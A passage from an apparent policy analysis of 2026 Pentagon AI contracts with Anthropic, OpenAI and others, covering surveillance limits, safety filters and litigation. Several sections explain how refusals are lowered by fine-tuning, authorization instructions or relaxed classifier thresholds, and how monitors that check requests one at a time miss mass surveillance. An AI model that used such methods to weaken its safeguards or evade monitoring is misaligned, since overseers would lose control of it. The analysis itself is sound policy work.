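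Moultrie knew of no law or court decision, including *Carpenter*, that required a court order for data that foreign adversaries, companies and private citizens can also buy. This position makes some sense, because it would be strange if China's intelligence services could buy a file that the American military could not. They may well be buying such data already. Wyden (2026) wrote in May that the Pentagon had confirmed to Congress that foreign adversaries use commercial location data to target American troops in war zones. But that use also shows how much the data reveals. The Fourth Amendment restrains governments and not advertisers because an advertiser with the file cannot put anyone in prison.

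The best public evidence of restraint comes from the DIA. According to Biometric Update's *FBI, DIA pressed on purchases of Americans’ phone location data*, the agency paid for a worldwide stream of phone locations and moved the American ones into a separate database. Staff needed approval from the agency's general counsel, oversight office and senior leaders to search that database, and they got it five times in two and a half years. That number seems small, but it doesn't show how many people each search covered, and it dates from January 2021. When Wyden asked in March 2026 whether the DIA still bought Americans' location data, its director replied that its purchases were lawful but did not say yes or no.

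Cotton, who chairs the Senate intelligence committee, defended the purchases at the same hearing, comparing them to police searches of rubbish left at the kerb, which the law allows. The comparison fits phone data poorly, because people know when they put out rubbish but may not know that their location data is being sold. Wyden has argued since 2024 that much of the trade is illegal anyway, citing a Federal Trade Commission case against one broker. The commission said people must give informed consent to the sale of their location data, and Wyden knew of no company that properly asked for it.

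### Cheap analysis and old rules

Amodei gave the example of purchased data. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may be harmless on its own, but a powerful model can combine them into a picture of a person's whole life, and can do this for everyone in the data.

The argument depends on what the rules cover, which is mostly how an agency gets information, whether by interception, legal demand or purchase. Once the agency lawfully has the records, it usually needs no further warrant to study them. That mattered less when people had to do the analysis. An agency with records on a million people could look closely at perhaps a few thousand, and had to have some reason for choosing those. The shortage of analysts protected everyone else, but that protection was never written into law, and an AI model can remove it without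 any change in the law.

*All Lawful Use*, a March 2026 guest post by anonymous writers on Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of searching a month of text messages for mentions of a dissident. Nobody could employ enough people to read them all, and a search for the dissident's name would miss anyone careful enough not to type it. A model could read every message and understand the hints. The writers thought it could even give each citizen a "presumed loyalty" score. Oliver Stephenson of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, made a related point in Nazzaro's *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears*. He cited research in which language models identified who wrote anonymous posts, work that would take a human investigator hours.

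The argument is mostly right about analysis, but computers have sorted phone records for decades, and an ordinary database can find every phone that visited an address. Language models add the ability to read messy text and judge what a collection of facts reveals about a person. The rules also cover some analysis, since the manual restricts searches of stored data. In *Chatrie*, the U.S. Supreme Court relied partly on how little effort it takes to reconstruct people's movements, which is close to Amodei's reasoning.

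Congress also knew that agencies were buying data and left the practice legal. In 2024 the House passed a bill to require warrants for these purchases, but the Senate did not take it up. Lawmakers may not have considered, however, that an agency could read everything it buys.

### The replies

The Pentagon says that it does not want to do any of this and that the law already forbids it. Emil Michael, who negotiated with Amodei, told the publication Pirate Wires that the Pentagon is "not the FBI" and that it was "crazy" to suggest the Pentagon wanted to spy on Americans. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Nazzaro that the Pentagon seemed unlikely to want Claude for mass surveillance, given the restrictions in American law.

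Those restrictions are stronger than Anthropic's supporters sometimes admit. The Privacy Act of 1974 generally bars federal agencies from keeping records of how citizens and permanent residents exercise First Amendment rights such as speech, worship and protest. It makes exceptions for authorized law enforcement and for records that a statute or the person concerned permits. A loyalty score for every citizen would be very hard to reconcile with the Act or to describe as foreign intelligence.

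Existing law is a much weaker barrier to a project with a respectable purpose, such as looking for spies near military bases. Its effect also depends on who interprets it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, lawyers in the Bush administration concluded that the president could authorize the bulk collection of Americans' phone and internet records without warrants. Justice Department officials threatened to resign over the program, and Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records only in 2015. For years, then, an administration carried out what many Americans would call mass surveillance, backed by a legal opinion that it was lawful. Michael's remark about the FBI doesn't help much here, because the NSA, which collected those records, is part of the Pentagon.

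Another reply accepts that the law has gaps but denies that a company should fill them. On this view, the senators who chose not to restrict data purchases answer to voters, and if Anthropic restores by contract a limit that failed in the Senate, the limit's supporters get their way without persuading anyone. Security Management quotes Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, as writing that Anthropic would probably have been much more comfortable selling to the military if Congress had set rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

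Amodei largely agrees. He told CBS News that it was "Congress's job" to deal with the problem in the long run, so he was defending the exception as a stopgap. But the exception does little to protect people whose records are being analyzed if the government can use a competitor's model instead.

### Profiles of one million people

Suppose a Pentagon intelligence agency wants to find people a foreign government might recruit as spies. It decides to profile one million residents who are not under suspicion, in a city with several military bases.

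The agency starts by buying a month of phone locations. If the records were as dense as Google's in *Chatrie*, they would contain 21,600 points per person, or 21.6 billion in all, though brokers' data is usually patchier. Ordinary software reduces each person's points to a list of places and times. Under Moultrie's 2023 reading, this needs no court order. A judge might well disagree after *Chatrie*, but the Supreme Court has not decided the point. The agency's head would probably have to approve the purchase because of its size.

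The location records contain advertising identifiers but no names. However, a phone that spends every night in the same house probably belongs to someone who lives there, and brokers sell lists of who lives where. No statute specifically forbids matching the records to those lists, but doing so undermines ICE's argument that this kind of data is different, because the agency then knows whose phone it is.

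Next the agency copies the residents' public posts, which requires no warrant because anyone can read them. The Privacy Act is a more serious obstacle because the posts are full of politics and religion. The agency could claim the law enforcement exception or tell the model to ignore those subjects, but it is hard to see how the model could assess someone's sympathies without them.

Brokers also sell purchase histories and browsing records. Purchase histories resemble the bank records that the Supreme Court left unprotected in the 1970s, so the Fourth Amendment argument for protecting them is weak. Browsing records are more like location data. As Laperruque and Ringrose read *Chatrie*, a court should ask how sensitive the data is and whether the customer wanted the company to see or use it. A visit to a suicide hotline's website, for example, is sensitive, and few visitors would want a broker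 to know about it.

Finally, the agency joins the records and has a model write a one-page profile of each person. Combining lawfully held data requires no separate warrant, and this is the step Amodei had in mind. The manual's limits on searching and keeping data still apply, and the Privacy Act normally requires a public notice when an agency creates a new set of files it can look up by name. Soldiers could not arrest anyone based on a profile, but the agency could send it to the FBI.

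The cost depends on the length of the files and the price of the model. Developers charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. Assume 20,000 tokens of records per person (about 15,000 words), a 1,000-token profile, and illustrative prices of $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written. A classified system might cost much more.

Each profile then costs 2 cents to read and half a cent to write, so a million cost $25,000, or $250,000 at ten times the price. Analysts who need an hour to read each file and half an hour to write it up would take 1.5 million hours, a year's work for more than 800 people, and cost $150 million at $100 an hour. The data would now be the main expense, because even at a dollar per person it would cost $1 million, forty times the $25,000 for the model.

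The profiles would not be very good at finding spies. Suppose 100 of the million residents work for a foreign government, and the model flags 99% of them along with 1% of everybody else. It would flag 99 spies and 9,999 innocent people. Someone would still have to investigate them all, and there would be too few staff to do it. Some of the innocent people would therefore avoid investigation, but there would still be a file on each of them.

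The same files would work much better for listing everyone who attended a particular rally, which neither side says it wants, than for the project's stated purpose. The location data already shows who was there, so nobody has to guess at motives. A declassified report for the Office of the Director of National Intelligence warned in 2022 that commercial data could identify every person at a protest, according to Biometric Update.

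### How both sides could disclaim mass surveillance

The Pentagon and Anthropic could both sincerely reject mass surveillance and still disagree about whether Claude may write those profiles. The Pentagon could describe the project as counterintelligence, with an authorized mission, a lawful purchase and an official's approval. Anthropic would focus on the fact that it covers a million people in the United States whom nobody suspects of anything.

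Narrow official definitions make this worse. According to Astral Codex Ten, the government uses "mass domestic surveillance" to mean searching its databases en masse, not building them. It has sometimes used "collect" just as narrowly. In 2013 Wyden asked James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data at all on millions of Americans, and Clapper answered no. The Pentagon's 2016 manual moved closer to ordinary English by counting information as collected when an agency receives it. But nothing requires the Pentagon to give "surveillance" its ordinary meaning when it reads a contract.

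Data bought in bulk is the clearest example of the disagreement, because no official has intercepted or demanded aning. An agency can regard the data as an ordinary purchase and believe that surveillance starts when an analyst picks out a person. Anthropic's exception covers analysis as well as collection, so it applies however the agency obtained the data.

Messages that an agency collects incidentally are harder for both sides. If Claude translates a foreign official's emails and some of them are to a cousin in Texas, that is ordinary foreign intelligence, which Amodei supports. If an analyst then has Claude read every stored message from Americans and list the senders who seem hostile to the government, that is mass surveillance by almost any definition, even though the agency obtained the messages in the same way.

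Under the lawful-use requirement, the Pentagon's lawyers would decide which requests were lawful, unless a court intervened. Sometimes a single agency's lawyers make that decision alone. When Wyden asked whether the Pentagon's general counsel had endorsed the DIA's view that *Carpenter* does not apply to purchases, Moultrie replied that each agency and its own counsel were responsible for staying within the law, and that the DIA's lawyers had supported its program. Outsiders may not learn of such an interpretation for a long time. Wyden needed almost three years to make the NSA's purchases of internet records public, and succeeded only after he blocked the nomination of its next director. A vendor, lacking a senator's powers, would have little chance of learning how an agency's lawyers had interpreted the law.

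Anthropic's exception doesn't depend on what is lawful, but it does depend on what counts as "mass". A search covering everyone on one street is presumably too small to count and one covering a city is presumably large enough, but the two sides could disagree about anything in between. A better clause might name the practice instead of using either word. For example, it could exclude the analysis of purchased records on more than a stated number of people in the United States without individual suspicion. The Pentagon could still refuse such a clause, but both sides would know which practice it was refusing to rule out.

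## OpenAI's agreement: limits written into a lawful-use contract

OpenAI accepted the lawful-use requirement on 27 February 2026, a few hours after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. It said the Pentagon had still agreed to limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, the two issues over which talks with Anthropic had failed. It also claimed a limit on high-stakes automated decisions, such as those made by a "social credit" system that scores citizens. If OpenAI did obtain these limits, a vendor can accept the lawful-use requirement and still prohibit some lawful uses.

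The public has seen only part of the contract. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) reproduces two paragraphs and two sentences that the parties added on 2 March. OpenAI has said government rules bar it from publishing the rest because the contract is for a classified system. When The Intercept (2026) asked for specific wording in March, a spokesperson sent links to Altman's earlier public statements. Another clause could strengthen or cancel the published terms, so any reading of them is provisional.

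### The published terms

The contract lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". The system may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, or take over other high-stakes decisions that the same rules reserve for a person. Before using the AI in an autonomous or semi-autonomous system, the Pentagon must do the testing required by Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons.

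For intelligence work, the contract requires the Pentagon to follow the Fourth Amendment, the main surveillance statutes and Executive Order 12333 when it handles private information. It forbids "unconstrained monitoring" of US persons' private information, "as consistent with these authorities".

Critics quickly asked about data that brokers sell, which might not count as private. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, answered that the company couldn't stop an agency from buying commercial datasets (Kahn, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*, 2026). Altman then asked Emil Michael, who had also negotiated with Anthropic, to rework the contract. By Monday 2 March they had agreed on new wording, but nobody had formally signed it (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026).

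Under the new wording, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", consistent with applicable laws. In a second sentence, the Pentagon states that it understands this to rule out deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring, "including through the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". Altman told employees he shouldn't have rushed to announce the deal on the Friday, and that it "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

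### Limits that depend on other rules

The weapons clause applies only where some other rule requires human control. No statute requires it, and the standard in Directive 3000.09 is "appropriate levels of human judgment", which a commander can exercise without controlling the weapon. The Pentagon could therefore argue that the clause forbids nothing at present. OpenAI could reply that parties don't normally write a sentence that has no effect, but the Pentagon's reading is closer to the text. The Pentagon would also be interpreting its own policy, which would make a supplier's challenge even harder. Anthropic's exception would have covered these weapons regardless of the Pentagon's policy.

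The phrase "consistent with applicable laws" creates a similar problem for the surveillance limit. The sentence could ban all domestic surveillance and mention the law only for emphasis, or it could ban only surveillance that is already illegal. Tillipman prefers the second reading because the published terms consistently tie OpenAI's limits to authorities that the government interprets.

The reference to purchased data is a good argument against her. The Pentagon believes it may lawfully buy such data, so a sentence forbidding its use for surveillance would be nearly pointless if it covered only unlawful surveillance. This is the best evidence in the published terms that OpenAI obtained a limit beyond the law. But the sentence only records what the Pentagon "understands" the ban to mean. A later official could claim to understand it differently, and OpenAI would have to persuade whoever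 settles the dispute that the earlier understanding is still binding.

### "Intentionally"

The ban covers only intentional surveillance. Tillipman warns that this wording could exclude cases in which information about particular Americans emerges as a by-product of a broader task. The government has relied on a similar distinction before, when it called its gathering of Americans' messages under Section 702 "incidental" collection.

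The officer in the earlier example wants to search purchased phone records for people who visited several military bases. Most of those people are US persons, and the officer is deliberately using commercial data to learn where they went. On a plain reading, the amendment forbids this search, as Anthropic's exception would.

The Pentagon's lawyers could say the purpose was to find an attacker, who might be foreign, and that everyone else's records were incidental. They could also argue that "tracking" and "monitoring" mean watching someone over time, which a single search does not do. To win the argument afterwards, OpenAI would need evidence of what the officer intended, and most of that evidence would be in classified files.

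### The law "as they exist today"

OpenAI says its contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so that later changes would not loosen its limits. Mulligan gave this as a reason for writing the laws into the contract. The published wording only partly supports OpenAI's claim.

Directive 3000.09 is the only authority the contract ties to a particular version, dated 25 January 2023. That date appears in the sentence about testing. The sentence about human control refers only to "Department policy", and the permission for all lawful purposes has no date either. If Hegseth relaxes the directive, as Trump's June order allows, OpenAI can insist on the old testing rules but has a weaker case for any old rule on human control.

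Charles Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, made a similar distinction in Kahn's article. He thought the contract seemed to hold the Pentagon to existing interpretations of surveillance law, but noted that the Pentagon can change its own policies whenever it wants. Astral Codex Ten was more sceptical. The blog and a national security lawyer it consulted considered it highly unusual to read "lawful" as meaning lawful on the day of signing.

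Fixing the rules as of a certain date would matter only if they were later loosened. The Pentagon must obey stricter rules anyway, including any that courts derive from the Supreme Court's June decision on phone location records. But if a president loosened Executive Order 12333, the Pentagon would probably apply the new version, and OpenAI would have to base its objection on an interpretation it has explained publicly but not shown in the contract.

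### The exclusion of intelligence agencies

According to OpenAI, the Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the company's services without a new agreement. This may be the clearest limit, because it depends on who the user is rather than what the user intends. OpenAI could enforce it by declining to open accounts for those agencies, if the contract lets it control access.

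However, OpenAI has not published any contract wording for the exclusion, so outsiders can't tell which offices count as intelligence agencies. The original terms include a paragraph on "intelligence activities", which suggests that the parties expected some intelligence work. Analysts on the staff of a regional military command, for example, do intelligence work but don't belong to an intelligence agency.

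A separate contract shows how narrow the exclusion might be. Poulson found in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that OpenAI already had a $3.5 million contract with the military's cyberwarfare command when it announced the exclusion. Cyber Command is not an intelligence agency, so the contract is compatible with the exclusion. But Paul Nakasone, an OpenAI board member, used to run Cyber Command and the NSA at the same time.

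The Pentagon can't remove this exclusion alone, since a new agreement needs OpenAI's signature. The two could sign one without telling the public.

### What OpenAI can do about a violation

OpenAI has said it could terminate the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms. In March it didn't identify the type of contract, which determines OpenAI's other remedies. Papers The Intercept later obtained suggest that the classified deal is an amendment to OpenAI's July 2025 prototype agreement. Anthropic's agreement from the same round was an other transaction agreement, so OpenAI's probably is too. In that case, the Contract Disputes Act doesn't apply, and OpenAI has only the procedures it negotiated.

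Termination is a poor remedy. Tillipman points out that the forbidden use will already have happened by the time a vendor withdraws. She also cites a Washington Post report that the administration would have used government powers to keep Claude if Anthropic had tried to withdraw it before a replacement was ready. A vendor that terminates over an ambiguous clause also risks breaching the contract itself, so vaguer wording makes OpenAI less likely to use its right to terminate.

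### How the safety stack works

OpenAI's main answer to these problems is its safety stack, a set of filters, monitoring and access controls around its models. According to *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026), Altman told employees on the day of the deal that the Pentagon would let OpenAI build the stack, choose which models to deploy and where, and keep them in the cloud. He also said that if a model refused a task, the government would not force OpenAI to make it comply.

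In a cloud deployment, the models run on servers that military users connect to, and OpenAI does not give the Pentagon a copy to install on a device such as a drone. Each request can then pass through classifiers, usually smaller models that estimate how likely a request or an answer is to break a rule. If the estimate is too high, the system refuses. OpenAI may also train the main model to resist requests that cross its limits. Engineers with security clearances help the military use the system, and cleared safety researchers are supposed to be involved too.

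OpenAI argues that this protects people better than Anthropic's approach did. Mulligan told critics that usage policies "are not a guarantee of anything" by themselves. Boaz Barak, who works on AI safety at OpenAI, thought people at Anthropic had "unrealistic expectations" of what a contract could do, since companies would always depend partly on how the Pentagon interpreted it. The court record supports them on one point, since Anthropic's monitor on Claude Gov could not block anything. A working filter can stop a forbidden use before it happens, without a lawsuit.

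The stack has gaps, though. OpenAI claims that cloud deployment rules out fully autonomous weapons because they would need a model on the device itself. Astral Codex Ten replies that a model in the cloud can steer a drone remotely, just as a human pilot does. An enemy can jam a drone's connection, which gives designers a reason to prefer an onboard model, but a missile battery connected by cable to a nearby base wouldn't have that problem.

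Mass surveillance is harder to filter because each step can look innocent. A request to summarize one person's movements might come from a legitimate investigation, and a classifier that checks requests one at a time would not detect that it was one of a million. OpenAI could detect the pattern by counting requests across many users, but it would still need to know where the records came from, because purchased location data can look like data that police obtained with a warrant.

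Cleared staff might be able to discover violations, but the lawyer whom Astral Codex Ten consulted doubted that the Pentagon would give them a meaningful role in sensitive work. Staff who discovered a violation also couldn't freely describe classified work to colleagues without clearances or to the public.

### When a filter blocks a lawful request

Military lawyers could approve a search of purchased records that OpenAI's filter then blocks. The Pentagon could cite its right to use the system for all lawful purposes, and OpenAI could cite the "full discretion" it says it has over the stack. Tillipman asks which provision would control, but the published terms contain no answer.

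The permission is subject to "well-established safety and oversight protocols", and OpenAI could argue that its stack is one of these. The Pentagon would presumably answer that the phrase means the department's own protocols, and that a filter OpenAI wrote recently and can change at any time is not well established.

Altman's private remarks are most favourable to OpenAI on refusals. He told employees in early March that agencies could not make a model perform a task it refused, according to Tom's Guide's *Leaked transcript*. He also told them that they did not get to weigh in on military decisions, such as whether to strike Iran. But a filter that blocks a lawful request affects a military decision, even if its designers never discuss the operation.

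This makes the Pentagon's acceptance of the stack puzzling. Tillipman thinks the government preferred OpenAI's contract because it removed the risk that a vendor would disable a model during an operation. The contract's wording may remove that risk, but a cloud filter that OpenAI can update creates more of it than Anthropic's terms did, since Anthropic could only complain. Either the Pentagon trusted OpenAI not to interfere, or it expected OpenAI to adjust the filter whenever the filter blocked a use the Pentagon wanted.

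Critics expect the second. The broad reading of Hegseth's January memorandum supports them, since it covers filters as well as contract terms. Altman hoped that having the best models would persuade the government to keep working with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also expected a competitor, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted. By his account, the protection depends on OpenAI's models being so much better than the alternatives that the government will tolerate the safety stack. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, publicly called the additional restrictions "window dressing".

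OpenAI can fairly answer that contract terms also last only while the customer tolerates them, as Anthropic discovered. A filter at least works until OpenAI's engineers change it, which they could refuse to do. The arrangement would be much stronger if the contract gave OpenAI an explicit right to keep a filter that blocks lawful requests. The amendment of 27 February has a section headed "System Oversight" that might include such a right, but the government blacked out the whole section before releasing the papers to The Intercept.

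### The "minimal refusal rates" dispute

Some of those papers, published on 8 September 2026, suggest that the Pentagon had wanted a very different stack. Contract modification P00003 lists "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models" among OpenAI's deliverables, and defines these as models that "are designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates". A separate document, which both sides signed on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded P00003.

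OpenAI denies that it agreed to this wording. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, told The Intercept that the document appeared to be an earlier Pentagon draft, that OpenAI had rejected the phrase, and that the Pentagon had removed it. Pentagon spokesperson Jacob Bliss said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI".

The government's account changed several times. The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and none of the released documents was labeled a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after reporters had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told them to disregard the confirmation. Days after that, the lawyer said it was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, without saying when. A Pentagon official, Trevor Tiedeman, suggested "stray voltage"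 in the handling of the request, promised an explanation, and then stopped replying.

OpenAI's denial is specific, and an official who processes hundreds of pages could easily release the wrong draft. The lawyer's first confirmation is weak evidence against the denial, because the lawyer may have relied on the same mistaken file. But neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon gave The Intercept the final text, which would have settled the matter. The version of 27 February has the same "Mission Models" heading, followed by a fully redacted passage. Bliss denied only that a particular phrase appears, so his statement does not rule out a different phrase with a similar effect.

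The dispute is about what OpenAI accepted. According to OpenAI, the Pentagon proposed the wording, so the Pentagon evidently wanted fewer refusals as well as broader permission.

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that "minimal refusal" probably meant few or no safeguards. It could also mean that a model refuses only the few requests it should, and the difference depends largely on how the model is engineered.

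### How engineers lower refusals

Engineers usually start by collecting requests that the model should answer but doesn't. A military set might include requests to summarize bomb damage or questions about an enemy missile's range. They can then train the model further on good answers to these requests, which adjusts its weights to make it more likely to comply. They can also tell it in standing instructions that its users are authorized military staff, or relax the classifiers around it.

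Training a model to help with target lists may also make it more willing to help with requests nobody meant to allow. After each change, engineers therefore test it on both the requests it should help with and those it should still refuse. The heading "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement" in the contract papers could describe this ordinary process.

Relaxing a classifier is simpler, because engineers can raise the score at which it blocks a request. Suppose military users send 100,000 requests a day, of which 100 cross one of OpenAI's limits. The two settings below are invented, but the trade-off between them is typical.

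| Filter setting | Acceptable requests blocked | Forbidden requests blocked | Forbidden requests answered | Share of all requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1,998 | 95 | 5 | 2.1% |
| Relaxed | 100 | 60 | 40 | 0.16% |

The relaxed setting spares military users about 1,900 mistaken refusals a day, but it also lets through eight times as many forbidden requests. The refusal rate alone does not show that increase.

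A perfect filter would refuse exactly the 100 forbidden requests, or 0.1% of the total. So "minimal refusal rates" and working safeguards are compatible in principle, and a better classifier can improve both. But if a contract sets a target for refusals and none for blocking forbidden requests, the easiest way to meet it is to relax the filter. And if the target is below 0.1%, OpenAI can't meet it without answering some requests that cross its own limits.

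### The agreements of May 2026

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to put their AI on its classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX (which by then included xAI) and the Nvidia-backed startup Reflection. Oracle joined the list a few hours later. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* describes the purpose as "lawful operational use" and gives no contract terms. A Pentagon spokesperson said some of the companies already had contracts while others were still settling the details, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

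OpenAI confirmed that its part of the announcement was the agreement it had already made public. Of the other contracts, Google's has been described in the most detail, by The Information in late April. Reuters repeated the description but could not verify it. Google and the Pentagon reportedly agreed that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control. The contract reportedly also mentions target selection, which OpenAI's published terms do not.

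Google's wording sounds broader than OpenAI's but is probably weaker. "Should not" is an odd choice for a binding promise, and the exception for appropriate oversight may apply to mass surveillance as well as weapons. The contract also reportedly denies Google any right to veto lawful operational decisions. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called the wording "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

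Google also reportedly agreed to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. In a press statement published by 9to5Google, the company said it remained committed to the view that AI should not be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. If the report is accurate, though, the Pentagon can ask Google to change a filter that blocks a lawful request, whereas OpenAI's published terms leave open what happens in that situation.

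*US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI* (Finley and O'Brien, 2026) cites a person familiar with one company's agreement, who said it provides for human oversight of missions in which AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously. The agreement also requires use consistent with constitutional rights and civil liberties. The source didn't name the company. The constitutional requirement adds little, because the Constitution already binds the Pentagon. The oversight provision could go beyond existing policy, which allows some weapons to attack without an operator's approval, but that depends on what the contract counts as oversight.

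Less is known about the other agreements, and some of the companies could not copy OpenAI's approach. Nvidia and Reflection make open-weight models, which a customer can run on its own machines. The developer then has no cloud service in which to put a filter, and a customer with enough skill can retrain the model not to refuse. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle run cloud services that can host other companies' models, so their acceptance of lawful use doesn't show what the developers of those models accepted.

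Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained on 6 July that the Pentagon had told Congress nothing about the terms beyond "lawful operational use". In her letter to Hegseth, Warren (2026) requested the full contracts and asked whether all eight were identical and what safeguards they contained on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The reported differences between Google's contract and OpenAI's suggest that the contracts are not all identical, although Michael had said he wanted every company on the same terms.

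Warren also asked whether the Pentagon had offered any of these companies narrower language than it offered Anthropic. The OpenAI amendment gives her good reason to ask. According to an Atlantic report that Kahn cites, analysis of Americans' commercial data had been one of the main obstacles in the talks with Anthropic. Three days after the deadline for those talks passed without an agreement, the Pentagon agreed to a sentence on that subject with OpenAI.

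## The August 2026 court ruling on a vendor's right to refuse

No court has decided whether the Pentagon may demand that AI vendors permit every lawful use. Anthropic sued over what the government did after the company refused, but did not ask a judge to strike down the requirement. On 27 August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco found those actions illegal. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld one of them under a different statute.

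President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Hegseth then formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a finding that shuts a supplier out of defense work. He relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to bring two cases.

### Retaliation for speech

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled without a trial because she found no real dispute about the important facts. Under the First Amendment, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have acted the same way even if Anthropic had not spoken.

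The government argued that it had reacted to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, and that such a refusal is business, not speech. It pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years but faced the measures only after the refusal. The argument is reasonable because the timing fits a reaction to the refusal as well as it fits a reaction to the publicity.

Lin answered that a company can speak on matters of public concern while negotiating a contract. She also looked at the reasons officials gave at the time. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". In his memorandum supporting the designation, Michael wrote that the risk had grown as Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

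Lin also doubted that the refusal alone would have led to the designation. The two exceptions had been in force for two years without anyone at the Pentagon calling them a security risk. The government told her it feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract said, and she took this as a concession that signing would not have prevented the designation. This second point is less convincing, because the Pentagon could say that a vendor who signs willingly gives it less reason to suspect sabotage.

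This part of the ruling protects what Anthropic said about its refusal more directly than it protects the refusal itself. If a vendor declines the clause without comment and the Pentagon simply buys elsewhere, the Pentagon has not retaliated against speech. If the Pentagon punished a vendor for a silent refusal, the vendor would have to rely mostly on Lin's other grounds.

### Notice and a chance to reply

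The Fifth Amendment generally requires the government to give notice and hear objections before it takes away something a person has a right to. Damage to a reputation qualifies only if the government has also removed some legal right or benefit. Lin found both, because the government had labelled Anthropic an adversary and had ended its right to compete for federal work.

She relied heavily on a decision about Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors that the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". The appeals court in Washington had issued that decision nine days earlier. Unless the matter is urgent, the government must tell a company about such a label beforehand, disclose the unclassified evidence and accept a written reply. Anthropic learned the factual basis for its designation only after it sued.

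The Pentagon might have avoided its main mistake by writing to Anthropic before it acted. Michael warned in his memorandum mostly that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation, which the company could have told him was impossible. The government argued that Anthropic could ask for reconsideration afterwards, but Lin found no urgency that justified acting first. A claim of urgency is also hard to reconcile with Hegseth's plan to keep using Claude for up to six months.

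### Contract terms and the definition of sabotage

The statute before Lin, Section 3252, dates from 2010, when Congress worried that global supply chains exposed military computers to attack. It covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. Michael reasoned that Anthropic's restrictive terms gave the company an "operational veto", and that this veto met the definition.

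Lin disagreed. She read the statute as aimed at covert acts, whereas Anthropic had openly stated what it would not permit. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that a vendor does not become a potential adversary just because it "stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms". This holding is the closest any court has come to recognizing a right to refuse the lawful-use requirement, and it would also protect a vendor that had said nothing in public.

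Hegseth had also skipped steps that Congress and the Pentagon's own rules required. He had to determine that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available and explain this to Congress, but he sent congressional committees six identical notices in which he discussed no alternatives. An obvious one was to stop buying Claude. The Pentagon's rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael supplied it instead, while he was still negotiating with Anthropic. He said his office had taken over this work for AI, but there was no evidence that the Pentagon had amended the rule.

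Michael's four-page assessment is dated one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation. Lin inferred that officials had written the reasons to justify a decision already made. Michael's email two days later, which said that a deal was "very close", strengthened that inference. The government did not defend Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic and conceded that no statute authorized it.

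Anthropic lost on some points. Lin rejected its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, because the company had not shown which limit he had crossed. She also ruled for several agencies that had taken only interim steps or none.

### What the Pentagon may still do

Lin's ruling does not require the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic. When she first blocked the government's actions in March, she wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. Michael called the March decision "a disgrace" and said it contained dozens of factual errors. In August she repeated that the Pentagon may choose its AI vendor and may lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic.

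The Pentagon can therefore keep the lawful-use requirement and refuse to buy from any vendor that rejects it. The lawsuit was about what consequences a vendor may face for refusing, beyond losing the sale.

Anthropic estimated that the full restrictions would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", while its direct agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million. By the company's own figures, the punishment would have cost at least ten times as much as losing that agreement. The estimate probably overstates what is still at stake, because it assumes Anthropic could do no business with defense contractors.

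Government lawyers described a much narrower designation in court than Hegseth had announced online. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, they said that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. They said a contractor could also use Claude under a general licence to write software for a military system, unless the Pentagon separately prohibited it. These assurances concerned the Section 3252 designation, so they do not settle how far the other designation reaches.

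### The appeals court's contrary ruling

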